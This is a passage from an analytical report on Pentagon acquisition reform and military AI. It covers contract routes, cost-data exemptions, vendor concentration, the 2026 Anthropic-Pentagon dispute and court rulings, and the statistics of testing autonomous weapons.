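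Pentagon buyers are wary of using these agreements for production. Of 18 weapon programs that GAO examined, ten had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts before production. Officials wanted more insight into costs and a lower risk of overpaying. One official who had signed a production agreement thought the government would have negotiated a better deal under a standard contract. But the 18 programs were mostly large missile, artillery and space projects, and officials considered the agreements better suited to existing commercial products.

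### Where the money went

Pentagon spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. Between 2021 and 2024 it totaled $62.9 billion, adjusted for inflation, and 90 percent of that paid for prototypes.

Recent figures don't establish Toh and Ayoub's claim that most of the money went to the primes, though it may be right. Their sources are POGO's *Other Transactions*, from 2019, and a 2024 newsletter article. In GAO's figures for 2021 to 2024, the four traditional defense contractors among the top ten recipients received $8.2 billion directly, or 13 percent of the total. Another $24.5 billion went to four organizations that manage consortia, which are groups of companies and universities that the Pentagon can invite to bid. These organizations pass most of the money on to their members, and the Pentagon's central records often don't show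 which members did the work.

In four consortia that GAO examined, nontraditional companies led about 50 to 60 percent of the projects awarded between 2021 and 2023. Their share of the money could be different, since one missile can cost more than dozens of small studies. About 94 percent of spending went to agreements with a significant nontraditional participant, but that participant might have been a subcontractor. The Pentagon doesn't know how much of the money reached nontraditional companies, so it can't show that the agreements have widened the market, which was one of the main reasons for giving up the usual checks.

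The Pentagon also can't say how many prototypes became products. It told Congress that 48 standard production contracts had resulted from prototype agreements in fiscal year 2023, but GAO found that only seven of the 48 were standard production contracts.

### Commercial products and cost data

The 1962 law on certified cost data exempts commercial products, on the theory that a company competing for ordinary customers can't charge too much. In the 1990s Congress extended the exemption to military products if they are "of a type" that the public or businesses use. According to Toh and Ayoub, Honeywell doubled the price of the Chinook helicopter's engine after the engine became a commercial item.

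The Pentagon has applied the exemption to licenses for Palantir's Maven Smart System and to the Navy's purchases of Anduril's underwater drones. This has some basis, since Palantir sells similar analysis software to companies that manage supply chains and Anduril says it uses off-the-shelf components. But few civilian customers need software that handles classified information or a drone that can carry weapons, so civilian prices are a poor guide to what the military should pay.

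Everything the Pentagon buys through a commercial solutions opening counts as commercial. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made these openings, along with contracts known as "other transaction" agreements, the default for buying software. The wider definition of a commercial product comes partly from the same 1994 law that Palantir invoked in court. A company that persuades the Pentagon to treat its software as commercial therefore gets a chance to compete and doesn't have to certify its costs.

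The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, loosened the cost-data rules again by raising the threshold for certified data to $10 million, from the $2 million set in 2018. The original 1962 threshold of $100,000 would be about $1 million in today's prices. Even the old thresholds exempted nearly all of TransDigm's contracts.

The same act exempted nontraditional defense contractors from providing certified cost data altogether. Contracts for commercial products and other transaction agreements generally don't bring a company under the full cost accounting standards, so a company that sells only through them can remain nontraditional however large it becomes. Palantir, which had $903 million in defense revenue in fiscal year 2025, qualified for an agreement as recently as 2024.

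Critics of the old rules argue that the paperwork drives new companies away. Toh and Ayoub reply that companies already track most of these costs in the normal course of business and can bill the government for complying. This reply is only partly convincing, because a start-up may have to set up its accounts before it knows whether it will win a contract. GAO has found that nontraditional companies see the need for a special accounting system as one barrier to working with the Pentagon. That is a good reason to exempt small newcomers, but a weaker one for exempting Microsoft, which can afford to set up such a system.

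### The November 2025 strategy

The Pentagon explained these changes in its Acquisition Transformation Strategy of November 2025. It called for putting the acquisition system "on a wartime footing" with a mandate to accept more risk, and it blamed the 1962 law for slowing contracts down. Toh and Ayoub report that the strategy would leave cost and quality to the "competitive pressures of the market."

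Relying on competition could work for products that several companies sell, but many major weapons attract only one bidder. Competition also does little for quality if the buyer can't tell a good product from a bad one, so relying on it makes testing more important.

Parts of the strategy might help. Under it, programs are supposed to gather feedback from troops and, wherever possible, use modular designs with replaceable components. According to GAO, the strategy would also adapt test plans to each program's size and type. Depending on who decides, that could spare a simple product pointless trials or let a risky one avoid necessary ones.

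### The middle tier of acquisition

The middle tier, unlike the other routes, changes how the Pentagon manages a program rather than how it signs a contract. Officials can use it to build a prototype that works in realistic conditions within five years, or to begin production within six months and finish fielding within five years. By law, a middle-tier program is not a major defense acquisition program, even if it costs as much as one, so the operational test office supervises it only if the office's director decides to.

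The Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of its most expensive middle-tier programs. Under its policy, the middle-tier route is for capabilities mature enough to prototype or field within five years, but the policy doesn't clearly require mature technology at the start. In July 2026 GAO reported that 18 of the 40 programs that joined the route between 2018 and 2025 had begun with immature technologies. GAO generally considers a technology mature at level 7 on a nine-level scale, when a prototype has worked in its real operating environment. Some of the programs started with technologies at level 3 or 4, which had worked only in a laboratory.

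Many of these programs have progressed slowly. Eight were still on the route, and in seven the technology remained immature. Another 11 programs had started without identifying their critical technologies, so they could not assess whether those technologies were ready. The Army identified the critical technologies for its new infantry combat vehicle, the XM30, only seven years after the program joined the route, and several were immature. The Air Force now expects its B-52 engine program to take 14 years from its start to deliver an initial capability.

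The F-15EX fighter did much better. Its critical technologies were at level 7 or higher when it joined the middle tier, and it reached full-rate production within five years. The comparison is a little unfair, because the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that has flown since the 1970s. But it supports GAO's view that programs need mature technology to move quickly, and that cutting reviews can't make up for immature technology. GAO recommended that the Pentagon require mature technology at the start or develop it separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

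The finding is evidence that a fast track can hide technical risk when nobody has to check that the technology is ready. The Army made a similar mistake with the Sergeant York gun. The finding doesn't count against start-ups, since established contractors run many of these programs.

### How venture funding works

Many of the newer companies using these routes used venture capital to grow. A venture fund buys shares in young companies and expects most of its profit to come from the few that become very valuable. A company usually raises money in rounds, and each round sets a new price for its shares. Investors profit when they sell their shares, often when another company buys the business or after it lists on a stock exchange.

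The share prices of companies such as Anduril and Palantir depend heavily on expected growth. A funding round in 2026 valued Anduril at $60 billion, double its previous valuation. That is about 66 times the company's defense revenue of $912 million in fiscal year 2025, although Anduril also has other customers. Toh and Ayoub attribute the rising valuations of both companies partly to projections that their government revenue can keep growing. Such companies could test their products either more or less thoroughly than traditional contractors do.

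### Why private money might improve testing

Unlike a contractor with a cost-plus contract, a company that develops a drone with venture capital has to pay for its own mistakes, at least until it finds a buyer. It should therefore want to find faults early, while they are cheap to fix. If it sells the drone at a fixed price, it also pays for any repairs that the price doesn't cover. A young company with one main product also has more to lose from a public failure than a prime contractor with dozens.

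GAO studied companies known for successful product development and found that they test prototypes with users early, review the case for each product at least every six months and drop failing ideas. They make their largest investments only after validating a basic version of the product. The Pentagon, by contrast, often commits money quickly so that it doesn't lose the budget to another program. But GAO chose companies that were already successful, so its findings may not describe a typical start-up. The customers of the companies it studied can also judge a product more easily than the military can.

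The argument also depends on private money paying for development, but the government often pays much of the cost, as it did with the $56.3 billion it committed to prototype agreements between 2021 and 2024. Where investors do pay, the government has weaker rights to technical data, so a company could test its product thoroughly and still not have to show the Pentagon the results.

Fixed prices can also discourage extra trials. The argument from reputation has a different weakness, because a failure can damage a company's reputation only if other buyers hear about it. Toh and Ayoub point out that public contract databases don't show whether a vendor has failed to meet its specifications. Military users can warn one another privately about a failure, but investors and Congress may not hear about it.

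### Why it might reward demonstrations instead

The pessimistic prediction starts from the same need to grow. Investors usually can't judge a classified weapon, but they can see whether the company has won a production contract. The company therefore needs to win one before its money runs out. Only about 14 percent of the Defense Innovation Unit's prototypes had reached production by 2023, so competition for these contracts is severe. A company can choose the place, weather and task for a demonstration, and a success may help it raise money. An independent test may produce a finding that delays the contract and lowers the share price.

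An example with invented numbers shows when a company gains from testing. Suppose investors will value a start-up at $1 billion if it wins a production contract this year and $200 million if it doesn't. There is a 30 percent chance that its product has a serious fault. A thorough trial would reveal the fault, but the company would lose this year's contract by fixing it. If the company runs the trial, its expected value, ignoring the price of the trial, is 0.7 × $1 billion + 0.3 × $200 million, or $760 million.

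If the company skips the trial, it wins the contract whether or not the fault exists. But if the fault exists, there is a probability *p* that it is later discovered and ruins the company. The expected value without the trial is therefore $1 billion − 0.3 × *p* × $1 billion, which is less than $760 million only if *p* is greater than 0.8. A company that cares only about its value would skip the trial unless it thought the fault, if it existed, was more than 80 percent likely to be discovered.

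The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If a patient investor would cut the valuation by only $100 million for a year's delay, the trial is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.1. If the Pentagon has become too dependent on the product to drop it, a scandal might cost the company only half its value, and on the original figures the company would never run the trial. Early investors who expect to sell their shares before the fault appears have even less reason to want a trial.

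Independent testing before production can reverse the result. If government testers are likely to find the fault before they approve the order, the company can't save its contract by staying quiet, so it does better to find and fix the fault first. The optimistic prediction therefore depends partly on public testing, even though private testing might seem to make it unnecessary.

One objection to the pessimistic view is that traditional contractors face much the same temptation. Their managers also want to reach production, and their bids for space programs were often far too optimistic. Publicly traded prime contractors also have to worry about their share price. But a single decision matters more to a start-up with one product, which may not survive a canceled program the way a large contractor usually can. The start-up therefore has a stronger motive both to get the product right and to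 hide that it hasn't.

Which motive prevails probably depends on how much cash the company has, how many customers it can sell to and whether anyone outside the company will test the product, not on venture funding alone.

### Did the older rules keep competitors out?

Defenders of the new routes can reasonably point out that the old checks did not produce a healthy market. One company had the Air Force's main launch program to itself until SpaceX sued, and the Army planned to pay for new software without properly considering whether it could buy existing software. An official at the Space Development Agency told GAO that other transaction agreements had helped it attract and keep companies that would not otherwise have worked with it. If the new routes bring in a second supplier, the Pentagon may have more control over both companies than it would have over a single supplier that had to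 certify its cost data.

The older system was also slow. Major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, and GAO describes them as built to "fail slow." The Space Force spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on new ground control software for GPS satellites before canceling it in April 2026. Troops waiting for a system that is later canceled have to keep using older equipment, which can also be dangerous.

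The reply is a stronger argument against some checks than others. GAO has reported that nontraditional companies worry about intellectual property, the time it takes to get a contract and the need for a special accounting system. Those concerns support simpler contracts and lighter accounting for newcomers. Independent tests are not among the concerns, although testing can add to the delays. GAO attributes the 12-year wait to programs that start with weak plans and unready technology, not to testing, and it wants more early testing with users.

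## How concentrated military AI has become, 2017 to 2026

Supporters of the new contract routes hoped to bring more suppliers into the defense market, while critics fear that the Pentagon is replacing five dominant contractors with a handful of technology companies. By revenue, that hasn't happened, because the newcomers are still tiny next to the five contractors. But some of them sell software that other companies' products need to work, which can make even a small supplier hard to replace.

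### Revenue, growth and valuations

In fiscal year 2025, Lockheed Martin earned $76 billion from defense contracts and RTX, formerly Raytheon, earned $35 billion, according to Toh and Ayoub. Lockheed Martin earned about 42 times as much as Anduril ($912 million) and Palantir ($903 million) together.

Anduril and Palantir are growing quickly, but growth is a poor guide to market power. Between fiscal years 2016 and 2025, Anduril's defense revenue grew by a median of 143 percent a year and Palantir's by 54 percent, the fastest and fifth-fastest rates among the 100 largest defense contractors. Anduril started from nothing in 2017 and had only $27 million in defense revenue in 2019. The ten fastest growers also include several construction companies, which do not dominate the defense market.

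Investors expect the growth to continue. In early February 2026, Palantir's market value was $324 billion, more than four of the five primes. That was about 360 times its defense revenue, although Palantir also has many civilian customers.

A high valuation lets a company raise money cheaply and spend it before orders arrive. Harper (2026) reported in *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard* that Anduril will put $3.7 billion of its own money into a Maryland facility to make parts for attack submarines. The Navy is supporting the project with a contract worth up to $2.9 billion, about three times Anduril's defense revenue in fiscal year 2025. Anduril doesn't expect to start work there until 2030, so the contract isn't evidence that the company is dominant now, but Anduril's share of defense revenue could be quite different in a few years.

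### Where one market ends and another begins

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of firms' squared market shares, depends heavily on which sales count as part of the market.

Suppose the Pentagon spends $1 billion a year on command software, which combines data from many sources and helps commanders direct their forces. Company A receives $700 million, B $200 million and C $100 million. The index is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.54, slightly above the 0.5 of a market split equally between two companies. An analyst could instead count command software as part of a $10 billion market for military electronics, in which 18 other companies sell $500 million each. Company A's share would then fall to 7 percent and the index to about 0.05, the same as for 20 equal companies, but the Pentagon would depend on Company A for command software as much as before.

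Economists usually define a market by asking what the buyer could use instead. If all sellers of command software raised their prices by 5 percent and the Pentagon kept buying it because nothing else does the job, then command software is a market of its own. By that standard, "all defense" is much too broad. Palantir and Anduril each have less than 1 percent of defense revenue, so a merger between them would raise the concentration index for all defense by less than 0.0002, but it might remove one of very few choices for a commander who needs targeting software.

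Outsiders can't calculate the index for each kind of military AI. The Pentagon keeps its AI inventories secret, and its intelligence agencies can classify what they spend. The known suppliers suggest that concentration varies a great deal:

| Market | Prominent suppliers | Signs of concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and other autonomous vehicles | Anduril, Shield AI, Saildrone, Applied Intuition | Low to moderate: several young companies have won major contracts since 2021 |
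| Command and targeting software | Palantir, Anduril | High: many users and other suppliers depend on these two companies' software |
| General-purpose AI models | Google, OpenAI, xAI, and Anthropic until 2026 | High until 2026, when the Pentagon began to spread its work among several models |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle | High: the four share a contract worth up to $9 billion, and four equal companies would score 0.25 |

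### Software that other products depend on

Palantir's strongest position is in Maven, which began in 2017 as a pilot project. Palantir, Google and other companies developed AI that could pick out people and objects in satellite and drone images. Maven now has dedicated funding in the defense budget. Toh and Ayoub describe Palantir's Maven Smart System as central to the Pentagon's plans to modernize command. The system lets users draw on the military's many data sources and analyze them with AI tools, and the Army has used it to identify and choose targets. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the system through 2029, almost three times what it first budgeted in 2024.

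The Maven Smart System becomes more useful and harder to replace with each new data source and each officer who learns to work with it.

The Army's dependence on Palantir also shows in its contracts. In 2025 the Army combined all 75 of its contracts with the company into a single agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The agreement covers Maven licenses, further work on that system, and a targeting station called TITAN. If the Army spent the full amount, it would pay Palantir an average of $1 billion a year, more than the company earned from all its defense work in fiscal year 2025.

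The Army hasn't committed to spending that much. It spent less than a tenth of the ceiling on its IVAS headset contract, for example. A single agreement also saves paperwork and may earn a volume discount. But separate contracts presumably expire at different times, and each expiry gives the Army a chance to try another supplier. A single agreement gives it fewer natural points to switch.

TITAN, the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, is a vehicle-mounted station that collects data from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground sensors. Its AI recommends targets for long-range weapons, and an analyst approves or rejects each target. In 2024 Palantir beat RTX to a $178.4 million contract for ten prototypes. In September 2026 the Army ordered eight more stations for $192 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*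 (2026). Palantir will receive $127 million of that, and Anduril will receive $65 million for hardware.

In a change from the usual roles, Palantir leads the program and L3Harris, an established defense contractor, works alongside it. The order works out at $24 million per station, compared with about $18 million per prototype. The increase could reflect the buyer's weaker bargaining power after the competition ended, but the two orders may not cover the same equipment and services.

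Anduril has a second role in TITAN. At an Army exercise in the Mojave Desert in August 2026, the TITAN stations exchanged data through Lattice, Anduril's software for connecting sensors, drones and their operators. Lattice was part of a prototype of the Army's new command system. The Space Force also uses Lattice to combine surveillance data from space, and Anduril's design for the successor to IVAS relies on it to warn soldiers of threats from the air.

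Other companies are building Lattice into their own products too. Responsible Statecraft's *New monopoly?* lists members of Anduril's Lattice Partner Program, including Oracle, Scale AI, the start-up Saronic and the established manufacturer Textron Systems. Similarly, Saildrone, which makes uncrewed boats, and Shield AI, which makes software that pilots drones, rely on Palantir for key components. Palantir can therefore benefit when another start-up wins a contract.

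Shared software helps troops by letting a drone from one company pass a target to a weapon from another. It also gains value as more products connect to it, which economists call a network effect. Even a rival with better software than Lattice would have to persuade many companies and military units to switch at about the same time.

Anduril also sells its own drones, so it could end up supplying software to competitors. It could then put them at a disadvantage, for example by connecting their products late. Lockheed Martin might have done something similar if it had bought the maker of its rivals' rocket motors. Responsible Statecraft gives no example of Anduril treating a partner this way. Merger control would not address this risk, because Anduril developed Lattice itself.

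Shared software also complicates testing. If a drone from one company uses targeting software from another and an AI model from a third, testers who see it pick the wrong target may need data from all three companies to find the cause. Each company has some reason to blame the others. A fault in the shared software could affect every product that uses it, so one thorough test of that software might be more useful than many tests of individual drones.

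### Partnerships and shared investors

Several of these companies are both rivals and partners. In December 2024 Palantir and Anduril announced a partnership, although Defense One's *Are AI defense firms about to eat the Pentagon?* described their products for combining battlefield data as somewhat competitive with each other. Palantir also expanded a partnership with Shield AI, which competes with Anduril in software for flying drones. Doug Beck, the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, hoped at the time that more flexible buying would encourage competition, but it was unclear, according to Defense One, how the partnerships would fit with that goal.

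Palantir and Anduril were also forming a consortium to bid jointly for military contracts, and the Financial Times reported that it might include SpaceX, OpenAI, Saronic and Scale AI. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft called this an intention to collude. That goes too far for companies that make different things, such as a rocket company and an AI developer. They would seldom bid against each other, and together they may be able to offer something that neither could build alone. The criticism is more persuasive for Palantir and Anduril, because some of their products overlap. If two companies that could bid separately to supply command software make a joint bid instead, the Pentagon can't compare their offers on price and quality.

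The companies also share investors. Peter Thiel cofounded Palantir and chairs its board, and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, was an early investor in Anduril. Joe Lonsdale, another Palantir cofounder, also invested early in Anduril. Responsible Statecraft reports that Thiel has also funded Scale AI, OpenAI and SpaceX.

Suppose an investor owns a tenth of each of the only two companies bidding for a contract. The investor earns the same whichever company wins but earns less if they undercut each other, and so would prefer that they compete less on price. The investor may not be able to make that happen, because managers decide what to bid and other shareholders want their own company to win. Shared ownership is therefore a reason for officials to look closely at bids, but it is much weaker evidence of reduced competition than a pattern of high prices would be.

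Large technology companies have also invested in military AI. Meta bought a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, which labels images and other data used to train AI, and hired Scale's chief executive. Toh and Ayoub worry that AI may end up "replacing one form of market concentration with another," and say it remains to be seen whether the dealmaking will produce real competition.

### Whether new companies can still enter

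The opposite view is that it has never been easier for a new company to sell to the Pentagon. SpaceX and Palantir had to sue for the right to compete, whereas Anduril reached more than $900 million in annual defense revenue eight years after its founding. Venture capital firms have put billions of dollars into military AI start-ups. The new contract routes remove much of the paperwork that used to discourage these companies, and a newcomer beat a prime contractor in direct competition for TITAN.

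Newcomers can also lose to other newcomers. The Army has spent more than $100 million on Scale AI's data labeling since 2021. But in 2025 a rival start-up, Enabled Intelligence, won a labeling contract worth up to $700 million from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images. That would probably have been harder if Scale AI had locked in its military customers. Anduril's plan to make submarine parts is also encouraging, because shipbuilding has lost more suppliers since 1998 than most other defense markets.

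This is good evidence that companies can enter the markets for drones and data labeling, where a buyer can add a second supplier without dropping the first. It is weaker evidence for command software, which is valuable largely because everyone uses the same system. A platform such as Maven can even make it easier for small companies to enter, because they can reach military users through it without building their own connections to the military's data. They then depend on the platform's owner for access to those users. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, reached the military this way, through systems run by Palantir and Amazon.

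### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 tested how much each depended on the other. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop military uses of their models (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. By early 2026 the military was using Claude to analyze intelligence and identify targets for strikes on Iran, according to Toh and Ayoub.

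Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put wording similar to "all lawful uses" into every contract for AI services.

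Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based part of his case on the company's own training and testing of Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the emails in which he made that case. Anthropic believed that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. It also believed that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

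The Pentagon held that the military, not its supplier, should decide how to use a product within the law. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, defended that position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Thayer's argument has force because such calls would be impractical during a military operation.

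But the limits were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, and couldn't alter a model or shut it down once the military had installed it. Anthropic would probably not have known if someone had broken the limits, so they posed little danger to an operation and were a weak safeguard for the public.

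### What the government did

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if the company refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to the military and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed a formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close."

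The Pentagon's power over Anthropic came more from its legal authority than from its spending. A dissatisfied customer normally buys from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch. Anthropic's customers were mostly civilian, so losing the Pentagon's business was not much of a threat. A ban on dealing with any defense contractor is far more serious, because those contractors include some of the largest companies in the country.

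The government still wanted the company's technology. In April Anthropic and White House officials discussed a possible collaboration on Mythos, the company's new model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos.

### The court rulings

Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under a law that Congress wrote to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She said the Pentagon was free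 to choose another AI supplier. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

Anthropic lost the other case, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology fell within the Secretary's responsibility (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

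For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those where a contractor has built it in. Lin rejected the much wider ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic.

In a memorandum supporting the designation, Michael warned that Claude might contain hidden biases or become less reliable over time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a deployed model doesn't change by itself and that Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before the military uses it, and Anthropic neither conducts nor supervises the tests. In the records they gave the court, officials did not explain why those tests would miss the faults Michael feared.

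On paper, this is the separation of seller and tester that Congress wanted in 1983. However, the finding rests on evidence from Anthropic that the government didn't dispute, and it establishes who does the testing but not how demanding the tests are. Cloud companies also have an interest in getting models approved, because they earn money when the military runs AI on their computers.

### Replacing Claude

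The Pentagon had agreements with four AI developers but depended heavily on one of them. Michael admitted in September 2026 that it had been "solely reliant on one model" and said this would have been a mistake even without a dispute. He reasoned that the leading model changes every month, so a military with only one could easily end up with an inferior product (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

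In March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. That period ended at the start of September, and on September 10 Michael said that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. Palantir had finished switching Maven to other models months earlier. On August 31, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's unclassified AI service (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had already been replaced with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

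Michael also said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar's company had carried out much of the switch, so both had reason to say it went well. Users' preferences don't show how often each model makes a serious mistake. But the military changed models in roughly half a year during ongoing operations, which suggests that AI models are fairly easy to replace, unlike the F-35.

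The Maven Smart System stayed in place, and Palantir changed the AI model inside it. If the Pentagon had to replace Palantir instead, it would have to rebuild the connections to its data and retrain users, and no comparable company is already doing that work inside Maven. The dispute therefore supports the view that dependence is greatest in command software, although the AI model's maker may be worth more and be much better known.

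Having other suppliers also gave the Pentagon the confidence to reject Anthropic's limits. Hegseth told the company in February that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. The other suppliers helped the Pentagon dismiss a warning from the company that knew Claude best, whereas the second supplier in the earlier example of a defective weapon helped the buyer get a better product. Anthropic's warning may have been too cautious, or it may apply equally to the models that replaced Claude. The Pentagon can only find out by testing those models for the uses that Anthropic refused to allow.

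## Testing rules for autonomous weapons and the cuts to the test office, 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon already had a testing rule for the kind of weapon that Anthropic refused to support. Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The rule applies no matter who makes the weapon, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also cut most of the civilian staff of the operational test office, which oversees such tests.

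### The senior review and its exceptions

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons neither bans them nor requires a "human in the loop," according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. People often assume it does one or the other. The revised directive (DoD, 2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but the Pentagon has never clearly defined that phrase.

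The directive works mainly by requiring senior officials to review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. Officials can stop a bad idea cheaply at the first review and can look at test results at the second, but by then the Pentagon may already depend on the supplier.

Many weapons don't need this review. The directive doesn't cover mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or cyber weapons. It also exempts some defensive systems that an operator supervises, such as guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The Pentagon can waive the review when the military need is urgent, and since 2025 it has had to report waivers to Congress.

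Outsiders can't easily tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to a congressional research report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Either the Pentagon had built nothing that needed the review, or it was keeping the reviews secret.

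The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide programs through the review. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that this turned a vague review into a usable procedure without adding major new limits. The Arms Control Association thought that clearer requirements could make approval easier. That isn't necessarily bad for safety, because companies need to know what evidence reviewers want before they can plan tests to produce it.

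### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The revision also changed what testing has to achieve. The 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that a weapon would work as intended, but they now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, called this "a softer requirement" in notes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023). The Arms Control Association found the new phrase six times in the revised directive and nowhere in the original.

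Scharre is right about the wording, but no test could have met the older standard, because a weapon that has succeeded in every trial can still fail in the next one. The new wording at least reflects this limit, but the directive sets no number for "sufficient," so program managers who want to move quickly can argue for a low one. The number chosen greatly affects the cost.

### How many trials are enough

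Suppose testers score each of a drone's attempts to identify the right vehicle as a success or a failure. If the drone's true reliability is *R*, its chance of succeeding *n* times in a row is *R*ⁿ. A drone that is 95 percent reliable has a 90 percent chance of passing two trials, so two successes prove very little. Its chance of passing 45 in a row is just under 10 percent. Testers who see 45 successes in a row can therefore claim with 90 percent confidence that the drone is at least 95 percent reliable.

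For any reliability *R* and confidence *C*, the number of trials needed with no failures is ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*), rounded up to a whole number:

| Reliability to demonstrate | Trials at 90 percent confidence | Trials at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 22 | 29 |
| 95 percent | 45 | 59 |
| 99 percent | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9 percent | 2,302 | 2,995 |

At 90 percent confidence, a drone that falls short of the standard would pass the test no more than one time in ten. Raising the confidence level requires relatively few extra trials, but raising the reliability standard requires far more because testers need many trials to have a good chance of seeing a rare failure. At the pace of the Sergeant York's battle trials in 1985, 230 trials would take about a year.

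A test that allows no failures can also reject good products. A drone that is 99 percent reliable has only a 64 percent chance of completing 45 trials without a failure. Testers can allow one failure, but then they need 77 trials to support the same claim. It matters who scores the trials, because a supplier whose contract depends on the result has an obvious reason to argue that a failure was the operator's fault and shouldn't count.

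The formula assumes that the trials are independent and equally likely to fail. AI can easily violate both assumptions. A drone might recognize tanks perfectly on open ground and miss nearly all of them under snow. Forty-five successes in the Mojave Desert would be of little use to a unit in Norway, and running the same desert scene another 200 times would add almost no useful evidence. An enemy who discovers the weakness will exploit it, so the drone may fail far more often in war than in the test.

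Testers therefore have to vary the conditions, which multiplies the number of trials. Two kinds of terrain, two kinds of weather, and radio links with and without jamming make eight combinations. Running 45 trials in each would take 360 trials. Testers can run fewer by using statistical methods to choose the most informative combinations, as DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) recommends.

Simulation is cheaper still, but testers first have to show that it predicts what happens in the field, and by law it can't serve alone as the operational test of a major program. In fiscal year 2025 the test office rejected one test plan and one program's overall test strategy because the programs lacked the resources to check their simulations.

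*Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's developmental testing office, describes comprehensive testing as a challenge for many AI components. CNAS (2025) suggested adapting the safety rules for tests, since uncrewed vehicles pose a different risk to human life from crewed ones. It also warned that a component's technical scores may not correspond to how well the whole system performs in operations. A company can therefore accurately advertise a high image-recognition score for a weapon that performs poorly in use.

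### When an update voids the evidence

Test results apply only to the software version tested. A missile's design may stay the same for years, but an AI company may want to release an update every month. Retraining a model can change its behavior in unintended ways, so a version that is better at spotting trucks could be worse at telling them from buses. Strictly speaking, the count of successful trials therefore restarts at zero with each new version. Repeating the 45-trial test after every monthly update would take 540 trials a year, and repeating the 230-trial test would take 2,760.

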